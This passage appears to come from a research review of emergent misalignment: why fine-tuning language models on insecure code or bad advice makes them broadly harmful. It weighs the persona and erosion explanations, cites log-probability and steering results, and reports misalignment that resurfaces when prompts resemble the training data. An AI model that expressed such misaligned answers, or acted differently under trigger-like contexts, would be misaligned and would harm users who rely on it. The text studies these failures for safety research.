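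The researchers could predict fairly well which datasets would cause which traits by checking how the training data activated the vectors. They also tested the method on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the conversations that scored highest for a trait showed more of it than models trained on random conversations, and those trained on the lowest-scoring ones usually showed less. This held even after a language model removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait. Steering a model toward a bad trait during training kept it from acquiring the trait, apparently because the steering already supplied the change that training on the examples would otherwise have made.

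Existing directions therefore capture much of what fine-tuning changes. But a vector that points from good responses to evil ones can't show whether a model has become more evil or just less good, because both changes move the model's activations the same way.

### The erosion account

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the effects of alignment training, so the base model's behavior returns. On this view, fine-tuning can cause misalignment without activating a persona. The model also need not forget what harm is, since Cao and colleagues found that models can still recognize harmful requests after their refusals weaken.

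Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and the instruct model after training on insecure code. In one test, the base and insecure-code models assigned similar probabilities to a reply in which an assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruct model assigned that reply a much lower probability. The table extends the comparison to 400 examples from each of several datasets. It shows the average log probability of a whole answer, so values closer to zero mean more likely answers.

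| Answers | Instruct | Base | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to TruthfulQA | −77 | −43 | −34 |
| Ordinary helpful answers | −124 | −95 | −82 |
| Openly harmful answers | −235 | −171 | −165 |
| Subtly toxic answers | −187 | −115 | −101 |

The insecure version resembles the base model on harmful answers, as Giordani's account predicts. But it also resembles the base model on correct and helpful answers, which alignment would not require a model to suppress. Post-training may have made the instruct model assign more probability to its own style and less to almost anything written in another style, and further training may then have weakened that effect. These figures show that some effect of post-training eroded, but not that the effect was alignment. Giordani's measurements of activations have the same weakness. In later layers, the insecure version's activations moved away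 from the instruct model's and toward the base model's, but they did so on harmless text too.

Giordani also compared the weight changes that training on requested and unrequested insecure code would cause, and found that they often pointed in opposite directions. However, Giordani first subtracted the average of all the changes, which can make similar changes look opposite. For example, suppose one dataset pushes the weights along (10, 1) and another along (10, −1), which are nearly identical directions (cosine similarity 0.98). Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. Nadaf did not subtract an average, and found that the first training step on either kind of insecure code pushed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct toward misaligned answers, with the unrequested kind pushing only about 7% harder.

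### Erosion or a character?

Fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores are far from fully matching the base model's, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply restore the base model's behavior. If it did, the fine-tuned and base models should do badly on the same questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared their scores question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, all seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the base model. Noise in the scores would lower the correlation, so there may be more reversion than it suggests.

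Zhang and colleagues also found some of the best evidence for erosion. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers do little to portray a villain, so their effect looks like erosion, while the extra misalignment from the downvoted answers depends on their content. The OpenAI researchers likewise saw mild misalignment and incoherence after five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written data.

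Both processes can occur in the same model. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice made features for refusal and for the assistant's identity less active and strengthened the villainous ones. In a version of Llama, adding back a weakened feature for the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. In other models, subtracting a villainous feature worked about as well. Correcting the misalignment this way therefore doesn't show which change caused it.

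A better test is to misalign a model that has little alignment to lose. The OpenAI researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose post-training had left out refusals and rewarded it for answering every request. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice misaligned this version about as much as the ordinary one, so the loss of refusal training can't be the main cause of the misalignment. But this model was still a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have undone other parts of its post-training.

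In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) first trained base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, only to follow ordinary instructions. Training on bad advice then misaligned these models too. This is strong evidence that broad misalignment doesn't require the erosion of safety training. It isn't quite decisive, because the instruction data was based on Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, so the models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant. A cleaner test would start from Pythia, whose pretraining text contains few assistant transcripts, and use neutral examples written by humans to teach it to answer questions. Researchers could then train one copy on bad advice and another on good advice.

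Misaligned models also don't seem to adopt one evil persona in every context. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding that a question's distance from the training data predicts how harmful a fine-tuned model's answer will be. Models prompted to be evil showed a different pattern. Most plausibly, many kinds of fine-tuning weaken alignment, and the content of the examples influences which existing behaviors become more common.

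### Could the persona account have explained the opposite result?

Marks and colleagues count emergent misalignment as evidence for their persona selection model. In a public discussion, a critic objected that they could have explained the opposite result just as well. Many people who write insecure code mean well but are badly trained, so if GPT-4o had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that insecure code suggests incompetence rather than malice. The critic wanted to see surprising predictions made in advance.

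One of the authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. By the author's estimate, about a sixth of them give everyone full access to a file without being asked to. The author also argued that it doesn't matter how common incompetence is, because the persona account only predicts that malicious behavior becomes more frequent than it was before. Bayes' rule supports this:

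odds of malice after a flaw = odds before × P(flaw | malicious) / P(flaw | well-meaning).

If one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious programmers add such flaws ten times as often as others, finding one flaw raises the probability that its author is malicious from 0.1% to about 1%, so incompetence is still the more likely explanation.

The rule doesn't determine how large the effect should be. If the model treated all 6,000 examples as independent evidence about one programmer, even a ratio of 1.01 for each example would multiply the odds by nearly 10²⁶ and make malice practically certain. The actual rates of 6% and 20% are between no effect and near certainty, and the persona account doesn't specify how much each example should count.

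The author acknowledged that a harmless result would not have been strong evidence against the persona account. This can be consistent with treating emergent misalignment as strong evidence for it. Suppose emergent misalignment had a 10% chance under the persona account and a 0.1% chance under rival accounts. Seeing it would then multiply the odds in favor of the persona account by 100, whereas not seeing it would lower them by only about 10%. But nobody can estimate such chances fairly once they know the result, so the critic's demand for advance predictions is reasonable.

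In another experiment, models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. The critic conceded that this result was harder to reinterpret.

### Does reversed alignment leave a trace?

Huang and colleagues studied how quickly alignment changes in both directions. In the simplest case, where each reply is a single token, the change in the share S of aligned replies after a small training step is proportional to

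S(1 − S) × [(a − b) · p − S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²].

Here a lists the probability of each reply among the aligned ones, b does the same for the misaligned ones, and p is the distribution of replies in the training data. The first term in the brackets is the effect of the training data. The other two depend on the model's current replies and tend to undo earlier training.

Suppose 90% of a model's replies are aligned. The second term is −0.9 if they all use the same refusal, but only −0.09 if they are spread evenly over ten refusals. Training on text unrelated to safety should therefore weaken alignment faster when the model has learned just one refusal. Huang and colleagues found that real models that had learned a single fixed refusal did lose their safety faster than those that had learned varied ones, even when the later training used ordinary harmless instructions. They couldn't measure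 the terms directly in models of this size, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm the mechanism.

They next trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones to reverse the effect, and then on safe answers again. The reversal was quick however long the first stage had lasted. To make the comparison fair, they started the third stage from checkpoints whose safety rate was within half a percentage point of the starting model's. Models with a longer first stage still became safe again faster.

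The first stage also had a lasting effect on the models' probabilities. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 in the starting model. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal of the safety rate, it was −1.041, which makes each token about 40% more likely on average. A pull back toward the base model can't fully explain the reversal, because the reversed model behaved like the starting model but its probabilities were different.

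Models can also retain some effects of misalignment after corrective training. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on bad advice and then corrected became misaligned again faster when re-exposed to it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem in GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the system prompt resembled the original coding data.

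Training clearly added such a trace, but the trace need not be a new representation. For example, a model could refuse as often as it did before safety training but phrase most of its refusals the way the training examples did. It would then relearn those examples faster without having gained a new concept of harm. Huang and colleagues also saw faster relearning when they trained models to write positive film reviews, then negative ones, then positive ones again. Models already learn to represent sentiment from unlabeled text, so faster relearning doesn't require a new concept.

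Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the safe answers used in the main experiment, so part of the trace could be its style. Researchers could check by using Qwen3-8B's answers to harmless questions in the first stage instead. If this sped up the later safety training just as much, the trace would have little to do with safety. They could also train a crosscoder on the model before safety training, after it, after the reversal, and after the return to safe answers. A feature that first appeared with safety training, became inactive during the reversal, and then became active again would be good evidence of construction. If the crosscoder found only old features with stronger effects on refusal, the trace would fit selection.
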